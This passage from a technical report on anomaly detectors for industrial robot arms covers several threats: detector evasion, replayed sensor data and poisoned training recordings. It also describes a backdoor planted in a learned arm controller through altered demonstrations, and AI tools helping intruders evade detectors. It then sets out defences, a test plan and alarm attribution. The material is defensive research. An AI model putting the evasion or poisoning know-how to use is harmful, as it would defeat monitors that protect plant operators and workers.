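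This is the best robot evidence for relying on channels the opponent doesn't control. However, the threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of normal pictures, which is nine a minute at 30 pictures a second, so a plant would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. The accuracy is also surprising, because a deviation of 0.2 centimetres for an arm reaching 70 centimetres is a change of about 0.16 degrees, while the camera's estimates had a typical error of 2.8 degrees. The method can still work because it subtracts errors that recur in every cycle. A slight timing mismatch between the replayed data and the real movement could also cause alarms, and replaying old data while the arm moves normally would show how much this contributes. Aftabi and colleagues say that the method needs a secure camera position and new calibration whenever the camera moves, and that they tested one type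 of robot on one task.

In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) improved an automated attacker and a detector in turn, using an ABB arm that stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid. The attacking software changed commands, sensor readings and settings, and used a model of the workstation to find attacks that differed from earlier ones. The detector then learned from the attacks it had misclassified. After 300 attacks on this arm, it caught 38 of 44 test attacks, nearly three times as many as the best competing method. With only 44 tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%. The attacks aimed to halt the arm or make it pause suddenly, which is easier to notice than a part placed half a centimetre too low. Hu and colleagues state that they gave the attacker generous access to make the tests more varied, not to imitate a likely intrusion.

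### Poisoned recordings

An opponent who can change the training data doesn't have to falsify anything later. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added recordings of attacks to the normal training data of 11 detectors for the same water treatment plant. The additions were up to 10% of the original data, but 1% was enough to do serious damage to some detectors. For the example arm, with six hours of recordings, 1% is less than four minutes.

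With 1% attack data in the training set, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. The score of a recurrent autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell from 0.881 to 0.440. Principal component analysis scored 0.813 with clean training data and lost at most 0.045, even with 10% attack data. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the attack as an example of normal data, so a similar attack later gets an anomaly score close to zero. Principal component analysis summarises all the data together, so a small share of bad data hardly changes the summary. An isolation forest lost no F1 score, but it missed 42% of the attack data even when trained on clean data.

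The study may somewhat exaggerate the damage, because Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so the attack data they added could come from within seconds of the attack data in the test. This fits an opponent who plants a recording of the same attack they intend to carry out, but is less relevant to one who plans a new attack. But the study was lenient in setting every threshold on clean data that included labelled attacks, which a new robot cell wouldn't have. It also tried adding random noise to the training data, which made almost no difference at the strength used.

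A poisoned model can be hard to repair. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered 5 of the 50 demonstrations from which a FANUC and an xArm robot learned to sort and pack objects. The arms worked normally until a certain everyday object appeared in the camera's view, and then made the planned mistake, such as dropping a screw, in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts. After further training on clean data, the attack still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 attempts.

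This experiment concerns the model that controls the arm, and the numbers are small. But it suggests that refitting a poisoned detector from its existing state may preserve the flaw, and that training a new one on checked recordings is safer. Zhang and colleagues also argue that monitors can miss such attacks because the arm stays within its normal limits on movement and force, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

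### How likely each attack is

The least plausible opponent in these studies is probably one who computes an ideal manipulation of every channel in real time. An intruder who controls the network can usually just stop the arm or encrypt its files and demand money, so fooling the detector matters mainly to someone who wants to cause hidden damage over a long period. But full knowledge of the model is easier to get than it sounds. If a supplier sells the same detector to a hundred plants, an opponent can buy one and study it.

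Tampering with a single sensor takes little skill but requires access to the building, so the most likely culprit is an insider. Contaminated recordings are a realistic threat because they can happen by accident. A technician who records the arm while a gearbox is already failing has the same effect as a saboteur who adds the data on purpose. The update channel deserves the most attention, because whoever controls it can silence the detector on every robot that accepts the update by setting a very high threshold, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

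Plant owners have often assumed that few attackers would reach a robot's network, because breaking in takes more skill and time than most plants are worth. The rise in AI-assisted intrusions reported in late 2026 weakens that assumption, since AI tools can reduce the skill and time each attempt takes. Suppose each attempt on the example plant has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one break-in a year is about 10% with 10 attempts and 87% with 200, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. AI tools could also help an intruder with the second stage, working out what the detector does and how to get around it.

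None of this shows that anyone is attacking anomaly detectors on robots, and most intruders will still want money or data. But a design that is safe only if nobody reaches the network has become harder to justify. The first remedies are ordinary ones, such as patching software and tightening control over who can log in. Janosik lists weaknesses in both areas among the easiest routes into such systems.

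### Defences and their gaps

**Authenticated sensor data.** The sensor and the detector share a secret key, and the sensor adds a short code computed from the key and the reading. The detector repeats the calculation and rejects any reading that doesn't match. A counter in each message prevents someone from replaying old ones. For the example arm, a 16-byte code on each set of 24 readings adds 17% to the data. This stops an intruder on the network from forging readings, but an intruder inside the controller can make it attach valid codes to false ones. The code also can't reveal that somebody has put a magnet next to the sensor.

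Sensors that are independent of the controller still work when the controller can't be trusted. These include the camera, the clamp-on current sensor and separate motion sensors like those that Mascolini and colleagues attached to their robot arm. But if the camera sends its pictures over a network that an intruder has entered, the intruder can falsify both the pictures and the controller's data. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, also propose comparing different kinds of sensors to expose attacks, mainly for vehicles and drones that rely on cameras and laser scanners.

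Physical consistency checks test whether a robot's readings fit together. For example, a joint that turns at 90 degrees a second for half a second must end up 45 degrees further on. These checks need little computation and are easy to explain, and the rules at the water plant show how much they can catch. They miss replayed data, which is physically consistent, and they fail against an attacker who can keep trying until something passes. A system should therefore log rejected data and alert someone after a few rejections, so that repeated attempts are noticed.

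In **adversarial training**, the engineer includes manipulated data in the training set. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains two networks against each other. One looks for the shortest stretches of a normal recording that it can overwrite with average values to raise the anomaly score, and the other, the detector, learns to keep the score low despite the changes. Only the detector runs on the robot, so the method adds no computing time on board. But every training example starts out as normal data and the manipulation always raises the score, so the training prepares the detector for manipulation that causes false alarms, not for evasion. Hojjati and Armanfard had sensor dropouts and spikes in mind and say their analysis gives no general guarantee. Tariq and colleagues also warn that, in image recognition, none of 13 recent defences withstood every attack designed specifically against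 it.

**Guaranteed limits.** Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, offer a mathematical guarantee in place of training. Their method adds random noise to a window many times, scores each noisy copy and uses the median score. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a manipulation of total size $r$ can't bring the median below the threshold as long as the share of noisy copies that score above it is greater than

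$$\Phi(r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, that share is 84%. Total size means the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to a distance that aligns two signals in time first, so that a slight delay doesn't count as a large change.

The guarantee covers only small changes. A total of 0.5 spread over the 12,000 numbers in the example arm's window allows less than 0.005 per number, about a twentieth of what Tariq and colleagues allowed their attacker. On the soil-moisture satellite data, only about half of the windows had any guarantee. The defence also helped against attacks beyond its guaranteed limit. On the Mars rover data, an attack lowered an unprotected detector's F1 score from 0.896 to 0.694, while the protected one scored 0.784. These scores use point adjustment, so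 they are probably too high. The default setting needs 1,000 noisy copies for each decision. At 67 milliseconds per score, VARADE on the smaller Jetson board would take over a minute per decision unless it could process many copies together.

With **signed model files**, the supplier or integrator signs the model, scaling values and threshold together, and the device refuses to load anything without a valid signature. This blocks replaced files and edited thresholds. It doesn't help if someone steals the signing key or if the model learned from poisoned recordings before it was signed. Staff need to be able to go back to an old version after a failed update, but an attacker could also bring back a version with a known weakness. A short list of approved versions on the device solves most of this problem.

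**Limits on self-updating.** *Online AutoML* (2026), which concerns networks of connected devices, describes the poisoning of continuously updating models as little studied. On a robot, an attacker can shift a channel slowly enough for the running average to absorb the change. The frozen reference and the cap on total adaptation work against this attack as they do against wear. With the earlier cap and threshold, the attacker can hide a shift of at most 0.9 amperes, however slowly they introduce it.

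Signed files, properly managed passwords and one or two independent sensors are likely to protect the example arm better than a specially trained model would. They guard against the more plausible attackers, and they don't require anyone to guess the type of manipulation in advance.

### A test plan to commission

An integrator can hire a security firm to carry out the tests below. The testers should not be the people who built the detector, but they should know exactly how it and its defences work, because a defence that works only if attackers don't understand it will probably fail against a determined opponent.

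| Test | What the testers do | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted channels | Recalculate the scores of staged faults, assuming that an opponent controls each sensor or network link in turn | The faults that each one could hide |
| Evasion | Look for the smallest change that silences a real alarm, first with the model file and then without | Size of the change, channels involved and hours spent |
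| Induced false alarms | Do the same starting from normal data | The same, plus the number of stops an hour |
| Replay | Play back old data while the arm runs a slightly different program | Time until the first alarm |
| Poisoning | Add recordings of one staged fault to 1% of the training data and refit | Fall in recall for that fault |
| Slow manipulation | Shift one channel a little each day in a speeded-up playback | Total shift before an alarm |
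| Files and updates | Offer the device an altered model, an unsigned one and an outdated one | Whether it refuses each one and logs the attempt |

The first test requires no hacking and should be run before the others. For a Mahalanobis detector, it takes one formula and the existing recordings, and it may show that all the evidence of a dropped part comes through a single cable. If so, the integrator can add a sensor before paying for the harder tests.

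Testers can do most of the testing on recorded data and a copy of the detector. The replay test needs the real arm, with nobody in the cell, the fence switch and speed monitor active, and the cell disconnected from the rest of the plant. Hu and colleagues' automated attacks are a useful model for this stage because they produce many different cases and record each one.

The results have to be read differently from those of ordinary fault tests, because an opponent looks for the one manipulation that works and then uses it every time. A miss rate calculated from staged faults is valid only if those faults are a random sample of what will happen. If a skilled team finds no way to evade detection in two weeks, the report should state that evasion takes such a team more than two weeks under the stated limits. Changing the sensors, network or model can open a new route for attack, so the affected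 tests have to be rerun after each change.

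## Explaining an alarm to the people who must act on it

When the example arm raises an alarm, the operator has to decide within seconds whether to let it keep running. A technician who arrives an hour later needs to know where to look first. If the gearbox then breaks, an investigator has to establish weeks afterwards what happened and what the staff knew at the time.

An alarm that gives only an anomaly score of 160 helps none of the people who must act on it. The operator can't tell a dropped part from a cold joint, and the technician doesn't know which of six joints to check. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) writes that the operator needs a verdict and a reason they can check. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems for *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. Some complained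 that alarms came with too little data and context to trace the cause.

### Dividing the score among the channels

Attribution divides the anomaly score among the channels. An autoencoder computes an error for every channel before averaging them, so the robot can report the largest few with almost no extra computation. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) does this and then uses a look-up table to map the affected signals to a named subsystem. A table for the example arm would map its 24 channels to six joints.

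A squared Mahalanobis distance can also be split exactly. In *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) give the share of channel $k$ as

$$\phi_k = (x_k-\hat\mu_k)\sum_j \omega_{jk}\,(x_j-\hat\mu_j),$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ are the entries of $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. The shares add up to $D^2$. The detector computes these 24 numbers anyway on its way to the distance, so the split only requires keeping them.

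These shares are Shapley values, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its players. Applied to a detector, the method switches the channels on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each channel is switched on. A channel that is off takes its average value. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that, for the Mahalanobis distance, this calculation reduces to the formula above. A neural network generally has no such shortcut. For 24 channels, scoring all $2^{24}$, or 16.8 million, combinations would take 13 days at VARADE's 67 milliseconds per score on the smaller Jetson board.

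SHAP, a widely used program, saves time by scoring only a sample of the combinations. A thousand would take 67 seconds. Grouping the channels by joint first also saves time, because six joints have only 64 combinations, which take about four seconds to score. It also suits the technician, who repairs joints rather than individual channels. *ShaTS* (2025) tested grouping on a water-treatment testbed. Grouping identified the right stage of the process in 19 attacks, compared with 8 for ordinary SHAP with its values added up by stage afterwards.

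A comparison with a similar normal example is easier to read, such as "joint 2 drew 1.5 amperes more than in the most similar normal lift". *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) favours such comparisons because methods that assume channels are independent end up testing combinations of readings that the machine never produces. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022), a method that follows the score from the anomaly to the nearest normal point had lower attribution errors than SHAP on both test datasets. The drawback is that the device needs memory to store many normal windows.

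The robot has to produce an explanation only after an alarm, and only the operator needs it immediately. The robot can send the operator an attribution that takes little compute, and a server can run the slower methods on saved data.

### What 80 and 80 can't settle

For the two motor currents with a correlation of 0.95, the reading (2, −2) had a squared distance of 160. The formula splits it evenly:

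$$\phi_1 = \frac{2\,(2+1.9)}{0.0975} = 80, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{-2\,(-2-1.9)}{0.0975} = 80.$$

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also divide the distance among pairs of channels. Here the pair of currents accounts for 156 of the 160, and each current on its own for about 2. The data therefore indicate that the two currents no longer move together, but not which joint is at fault. A failing gearbox or a bad current sensor on either joint could produce this reading.

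An uneven split can be more misleading. Suppose the third joint's current sensor sticks at its average value of 0 while the arm lifts a heavy part, and the second joint's current correctly reads 2. The squared distance is $4/0.0975 \approx 41$, so the detector rightly raises an alarm. But the working channel's share is 41 and the stuck channel's is 0, because the formula multiplies each share by that channel's distance from its average.

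The shares also depend on how the calculation treats switched-off channels. If it leaves them out of the model instead of setting them to their averages, the shares become 22.5 and 18.5. With two channels, both methods always give the larger share to the reading further from its own average, whichever sensor is broken.

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied the version that leaves channels out. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and falsified only the second. As the falsification grew, the probability that the test flagged the healthy first sensor approached 1. By the same formula, the second sensor's share grows even faster, so a ranked list would still put it first. The risk comes from giving each channel a fixed limit and calling any channel that exceeds it faulty.

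Another measure is how much the distance would fall if one channel were corrected. With the stuck sensor, correcting the first current removes all 41 and correcting the second removes 37, a near-tie that describes the uncertainty better than 41 and 0. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that this kind of measure always ranks a single faulty sensor first, while ordinary contributions may not. The guarantee assumes that the fault is the only deviation in the data, which is seldom true for a moving arm.

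When an alarm has equally plausible explanations, the technician can gather more information by moving one joint at a time with an empty gripper, or by clamping a separate current sensor around a motor cable.

### How an autoencoder spreads a fault

An autoencoder rebuilds every channel from a shared code, so one bad reading can spoil the reconstruction of healthy channels. Suppose four channels always have the same value in normal operation, and the network compresses them to their average. All four should read 1, but one reads 5. The average is 2, so the network rebuilds each channel as 2. The squared error is 9 on the faulty channel and 1 on each of the others, so ranking the channels by error still puts the faulty one first.

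But any weights that add up to one rebuild these normal data equally well, so training may not produce a plain average. If the network takes three-quarters of its code from the channel that fails, the code becomes 4, which gives the faulty channel an error of 1 and each healthy channel an error of 9. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) warns of this effect and adds that locating a fault rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the machine.

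ARCANA, a method applied in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025), looks for a small correction $b$ that would make the window $x$ look normal. It minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert (x+b) - \mathrm{AE}(x+b)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert b\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathrm{AE}$ is the autoencoder and $\alpha$ was 0.8. The first term is small when the network can rebuild the corrected window. The second adds up the absolute corrections, which favours changing few channels. In the four-channel example, lowering the faulty reading to 1 takes a correction of 4, while raising the other three to 5 takes 12, so the method picks the right channel. It can't resolve (2, −2), where lowering the first current by 4, raising the second by 4 or moving both by 2 all cost the same. It is also slow. The autoencoder that Mascolini and colleagues tested needed 445 milliseconds per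 score on the smaller Jetson board, so 200 search steps would take at least a minute and a half.

### Do attributions find the true cause?

Earlier studies of industrial control systems reported good results, but one used only ten attacks and another only two. Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of a sensor or actuator in two water testbeds and a simulated chemical plant. For each detected attack, they ranked the channels by error at the moment of the alarm.

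| Detector | Manipulated channel ranked first | Manipulated channel in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forecaster, one per channel | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, a statistical method, one model per channel | 18% | 47% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 24% | 66% |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 30% | 72% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |

Timing explains part of the poor result. The neural networks used windows of 50 samples, and attributions were usually best when the alarm came between one and two window lengths after the manipulation began. If the alarm came earlier, the window still held normal data, and if it came later, the rest of the plant had reacted and looked abnormal too. In one attack, the falsified chemical sensor's own error was too small to cause an alarm, and the detector only reacted to the plant's response over 100 seconds later.

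When Fung and colleagues instead used the window that began with the manipulation, LEMNA, which fits a simple model around the alarm, ranked the true channel about 10% of the way down the list on average, compared with about 24% before. An average of several methods did better still. All the methods had trouble with valves and pumps that are either on or off, which suggests that a robot's gripper valve would be difficult too. These were deliberate manipulations with a known target, whereas a worn gear changes several channels at once and may have no single "right" channel.

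There is little evidence from robots. Rhijnsburger (2025), in *The Applicability of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Failure Prediction*, studied a mobile robot that cleans manure from cow barns and plotted its anomaly scores on the floor plan. Two failures with the same cause, an ultrasonic sensor that gave a fixed value, produced different patterns, while a failure caused by wheel slip produced a pattern similar to one of them. Averaging many runs of one route did show where the robot regularly had trouble. Rhijnsburger did not test attribution by channel and had no labels for when each cause began.

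Some newer methods report broken relations between channels instead of single abnormal channels. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) looks for an actuator, such as a pump, whose effect on the sensors has changed. It resolved many pump faults that a simpler method left ambiguous, but for a fault in feed pressure it identified an actuator on the affected path instead of the root cause. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) traces disturbed influences between sensors, but its method still has to be validated on real industrial systems.

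Klymenko went further and tried to identify whether the cause was a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted in transit. In 260 simulated incidents with a tank and a heated vessel, detectors with fixed rules identified the type of cause correctly 90% of the time. Four language models given the same evidence were right 47% to 59% of the time. All four were small enough to run on one graphics card, so we can't infer from this result how the much larger models of 2026 would perform.

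### Do explanations improve decisions?

An attribution can be correct and still not help the person who reads it, so its usefulness needs separate evidence. The strongest evidence comes from image inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers each judged 200 pictures of electronic products. All of them saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and defective products, was 96.3% with the heatmap and 88.6% without it. Workers with heatmaps were no slower, and they overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others.

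In the same study, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Those with heatmaps also had higher balanced accuracy (83.8% against 79.1%), but they overruled fewer of the wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%). An explanation may therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured this risk with 32 participants. It counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict. Between 3.1% and 18.4% of explanations were misleading, depending on the system.

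These results may not carry over to motor currents. A factory worker can check the spot highlighted on the heatmap for a missing component, but an operator who reads that joint 3's current is unusual has nothing comparable to look at and may have to accept or reject the message without checking it.

Robot studies have mostly tested other kinds of explanation. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people fill a shelf with a robot that explained its failures. Whether people resolved a failure depended on both its type and how much the robot explained. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) describes a study with 30 simulated failures and hand-written explanations. Such a study can measure how much a good explanation helps, but an attribution method might not produce one.

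Fung and colleagues surveyed seven staff about what they thought they would use in a hypothetical display. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.29 to a list of ten channels that left out the true cause 5% of the time, and 1.29 to a list of two channels that left it out 70% of the time. Showing all 34 channels, which never leaves out the cause, got 2.43. These scores are opinions, and whether channel attributions help an operator make better decisions about a robot arm remains an open question.

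### Using a readable model instead

One response to these problems is to use only models that people can read directly. In such a model, the calculation that raised the alarm is also the explanation, whereas a neural network's explanation is a second calculation that can be wrong even when the alarm is right. The image study with 32 participants gives this view some support. Its 3.1% came from a system with explanations built into the decision, and the two systems that put a finished decision into words misled people more often.

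However, a model that is easy to understand can still misidentify the source of a fault. The linear forecaster in the table is the easiest of the five to understand and was the worst at locating the manipulated channel. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the model treating each channel separately, which makes every component that reacts to the fault look faulty. In the stuck-sensor example, even an exact split of the Mahalanobis distance attributed the anomaly to the healthy sensor. Complex models can also detect more anomalies, as MVT-Flow did on the can-moving arm.

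For robot arms, a third option avoids much of this dispute. The torque regression from *FactoryNet* predicts torque from commands alone, so a stuck sensor on one joint can't distort its predictions for the others. Its result is also easy to state, for example that joint 3 needs more torque than its movement should require. Fung and colleagues likewise think physical models suit robotic motion and need less attribution, provided engineers understand the machine well.

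An integrator who also needs a neural network can run it alongside a readable model and use the readable model to explain any alarm that both raise. When only the network raises an alarm, the message should list the cause as unknown.

### False alarms and trust

A good explanation won't help if staff have stopped reading the messages. In the survey by Fung and colleagues, operators described false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases", and two doubted that people would trust a model with a high error rate. If a detector catches 90% of anomalies but staff check only one alarm in five, picked at random, they find 18% of the anomalies.

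*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) suggests that trust in a robot can recover after it fails. Participants watched videos of a robot failing at a pick-and-place task, then bet on either the robot's next attempt or a fair coin, with $2 of their pay at stake. Once the robot succeeded, they saw it as reliable again, whatever kind of failure they had watched. The study concerned failed tasks, not false alarms. If alarms work the same way, each confirmed one would restore some trust, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the example arm's confirmed alarms would be too rare to help much, so reducing false alarms has to come first.

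Gupta and colleagues suggested software that learns from the operator. It would show every alarm at first, note which ones the operator dismisses, and gradually hide similar ones. But operators may also dismiss alarms because they are busy, so the software could end up hiding a real fault. The technicians' corrections in Abdelaty and colleagues' system carry the same risk. It is safer for the software to learn only from alarms that somebody has inspected, keep logging the hidden ones, and show a few of them at random.

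### What to keep in the alarm record

The operator, technician and investigator can all work from one record, which the robot starts and people complete.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:05:12.340, and the clock it came from |
| Task | Cell 4, program 12, gripper B, payload setting 3 kg |
| Model | Version 3.1, with a checksum of the file |
| Score and threshold | 160, with an alarm limit of 13.8 |
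| Channels | Currents of joints 2 and 3, 80 each; pair term 156 |
| Raw data | All 24 channels, from 5 seconds before the alarm to 5 seconds after |
| Message | The exact text on the operator's screen |
| Action | Operator stopped the arm at 14:05:20 |
| Finding | Loose connector on joint 3, entered by the technician at 15:10 |

Without the raw data, the record is less than a kilobyte. The raw extract adds 960 KB but lets an engineer recalculate the attribution later with a slower method or a better-placed window. Fung and colleagues recommend such later analysis because the moment of the alarm is often a poor time to calculate the attribution. Ten seconds of data is enough to diagnose a dropped part, but diagnosing a slow fault also requires the summaries from earlier weeks. The model version and threshold matter because a refit may have replaced both by the time an investigator opens the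 file.

An alarm message should include only claims that the record supports. Klymenko used a language model to write the text, and software checked that it named the cause the detectors had selected, used only numbers from the record and recommended a check that suits that cause. A fixed template replaced any text that failed. Almost all texts passed, but Klymenko rated 50 of them and found that 4 misdescribed the evidence. Response times ranged from 0.23 seconds for the smallest model to 15 seconds for the largest, and no operators took part in the study. An arm with a dozen known alarm patterns can use templates alone. For the pattern (2, −2), the template might read: "Currents of joints 2 and 3 no longer match. Either joint or sensor may be at fault. Test each joint separately."

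The action and the finding need separate fields, because restarting the arm doesn't show that the alarm was false. A technician should enter "nothing found" only after an inspection, and leave the finding field empty if nobody looked.

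## How the work divides between supplier, integrator and operator

A complete alarm record needs input from three firms. The supplier assigns the model's version number, the integrator writes the message on the screen, and the operator's technician enters the finding. Testing, drift checks and security work also need all three, so someone has to make sure it all gets done.

The argument that the system integrator should make sure the detector suits the cell rests on three claims. Each is at least partly true, but together they support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. The first is that what counts as normal for a robot depends on its task, tools and site, which the detector's supplier doesn't know. The second is that what an alarm achieves depends on the rest of the installation. The third is that the integrator is the first party to see all of this together.

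### How far normal behaviour depends on the cell

In *Domain Adaptation for Robot Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2018), Mahyari and Locher used data from robots working in factories. Locher worked for the robot maker ABB, and Mahyari had done the research there. They recorded one joint of a large arm for three seconds a day over 190 days. In that time the arm's task changed three times, and nobody reported a fault. They used principal component analysis to compare each day's data with the first day's, and the score shifted visibly at all three task changes. A detector fitted to the first task could easily have reported a fault on a healthy arm.

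Grambow and colleagues fitted separate models for their three factory tasks, all with the same design. This suggests that a supplier can reuse a design more easily than a fitted model.

The dependence is partial. In *FactoryNet*, a model that recognises the stage of the work cycle transferred reasonably well between programs and recording sessions on the same robot, but only weakly between the UR3 and the KR10. In the same paper, models trained on labelled faults worked within a session on the types of fault they had learned, but did little better than guessing on others. Both tests used classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they give only indirect evidence about detectors fitted to normal data.

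Mahyari and Locher tried to remove the dependence. Their software describes each day's data by its frequencies, looks for a common space where the first day and the new day line up, and measures the distance between them. The three task changes no longer showed up in this distance. On a second robot, which kept the same task for 148 days, the distance rose sharply on the last day before the joint broke down.

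That would let a supplier train a detector at its own plant and sell it for unknown tasks. But none of the tests included a fault that began along with a new task. The first robot changed tasks but had no fault, and the second had a fault while its task stayed the same. The team's simulated data included both, but the one anomaly came before the task changed. Since the method works by making new data comparable with old, it might hide a fault that begins with a new task.

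### What the supplier knows and doesn't know

Suppliers can learn a lot about their robots after the sale. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes a service that collects torque, acceleration and the ratio of idle to moving time from customers' robots. The service leaves out part variants and cycle times to protect customers' production secrets. If the example arm's current rose because the plant had switched to a heavier part, ABB could see the rise but not the switch.

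This ignorance comes from confidentiality, so a contract could remove some of it. The supplier also knows things that no integrator can. Suppose a certain gearbox fault occurs in each arm once in 20 years on average. An integrator that looks after ten arms will see it about once every two years, while a supplier with data from 500 arms will see it about 25 times a year. Evidence about rare wear therefore has to come mostly from the supplier, even though the supplier doesn't know what is normal in cell 4.

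### What an alarm sets in motion

The best-supported claim is that an alarm's effect depends on the installation. The same detector, with the same AUROC, might stop the conveyor in one plant and only add a line to an unread log in another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, calls detection without a timely, available response "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that even complete knowledge that a component works correctly doesn't show that the whole system is safe, because components interact.

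The acceptable error rate also depends on factors outside the model, just as the example arm's threshold depended on the cost of a jam. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that the field of use determines how much error or delay people can tolerate.

But much of the response is outside the integrator's control too. The integrator can wire the alarm to a lamp and a pager, while only the operator can make sure a technician is on shift at three in the morning.

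### Who sees the whole cell first

Robot safety practice already gives the integrator a similar job. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, says in its technical manual that the integrator must make sure somebody completes and documents a risk assessment before the cell goes into use, and must give the employer the results. Cells with identical equipment need separate assessments because one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. Hyundai Robotics' manual *Validity and responsibilities* likewise assigns the assessment of the integrated system to those who supply and use it. Hyundai has an interest in giving them that responsibility, but it also couldn't assess a cell it has never seen.

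These sources concern injuries, but their reasoning also applies to missed faults, because both depend on how the parts work together at a particular site.

The integrator sees the cell first, but may spend only three weeks there in June and never return. OSHA warns employers that trusting the integrator isn't enough, and calls for a formal check. A retrofit may have no integrator. If the plant's own engineers add a detector to a ten-year-old cell, they have taken on the integrator's work, even if no one has told them.

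The argument therefore supports making the integrator responsible for the system-level work until handover, but not for everything afterwards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers a better general rule by allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Physical AI* (2026) ties responsibility to what each party supplies or changes. Under either rule, a supplier that replaces the model and an operator that replaces the gripper each take on part of the work again.

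### Can the integrator do the work?

Many integrators employ mechanical and control engineers but nobody who has trained a neural network. They may also receive the detector as a sealed program, without its training data or any explanation of how it works internally.

An integrator can do much of the testing without opening the model, by dropping parts, unplugging cables and counting false alarms. *CUBICS* shows how the supplier's evidence could fit in. Each component gets a contract that states assumptions about the situation and the guarantees that hold in it. One component's guarantees become the next one's assumptions, and the safety case for the whole system links them, so nobody needs a single statistical model of the whole system. For example, the detector's supplier might guarantee a miss rate for dropped parts of 2 to 4 kilograms, provided the readings arrive within 10 milliseconds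 of each other. The integrator would then check the timing and stage enough drops to see whether the miss rate is believable in this cell.

A contract of this kind can only cover risks that somebody knows about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; they may not realise that they have created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several firms' products work together. Staging faults in the finished cell is the best way to check for this last kind of risk. If a supplier won't disclose even the weaknesses it knows about, outside testing can't fully make up for this, and the integrator should either use the alarm only to advise maintenance or choose another product.

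Making integrators do everything would be wasteful. Suppose developing a detector and testing its general design takes 200 working days, and fitting it to one cell takes 10. For 100 cells, the total is 1,200 days if a supplier does the common work once, and 21,000 if each cell's integrator repeats it. An integrator without specialists can hire them for the ten days, or use a Mahalanobis distance and plain limits, which its own engineers can understand.

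### What happens after the integrator leaves

After handover, the operator has the data, the technicians and the authority to stop the arm. The operator, rather than a distant integrator, should therefore decide whether a rise in current is due to wear or a new part, using limits and instructions that the integrator prepared.

Responsibility for updates is harder to assign, because often only the supplier can change the model. In *Data security is the foundation of trust in physical AI*, Fankhauser (2026), chief executive of the robot maker ANYbotics, argues that one company should be responsible for security from the sensor to the dashboard. He writes that a firm that builds software on another company's hardware inherits weaknesses it can't fix. He also wants to use what is learned at one site to update the whole fleet.

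ANYbotics sells that kind of integrated robot, so the argument suits its business. It is still a good argument for a walking inspection robot whose maker also supplies the sensors and software, since that maker does most of an integrator's work. But in the example cell, the arm, gripper, conveyor and detector come from different firms, and no single firm can fix everything. Fankhauser notes that data from industrial sites stays "locked behind the gates", so even a supplier like his depends on operators for knowledge of the site.

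Making an update and accepting it should be separate steps. The supplier builds and signs the new version. The operator decides when to install it, after somebody has run the cell's own tests on it. Testing delays installation, which matters if the update closes a security hole. In that case, until the tests are done, the operator can disconnect the detector from the plant network, or switch it off and rely on the plain limits. There is little research to guide these decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that most studies test a single detector or release, and few follow a system through repeated updates.

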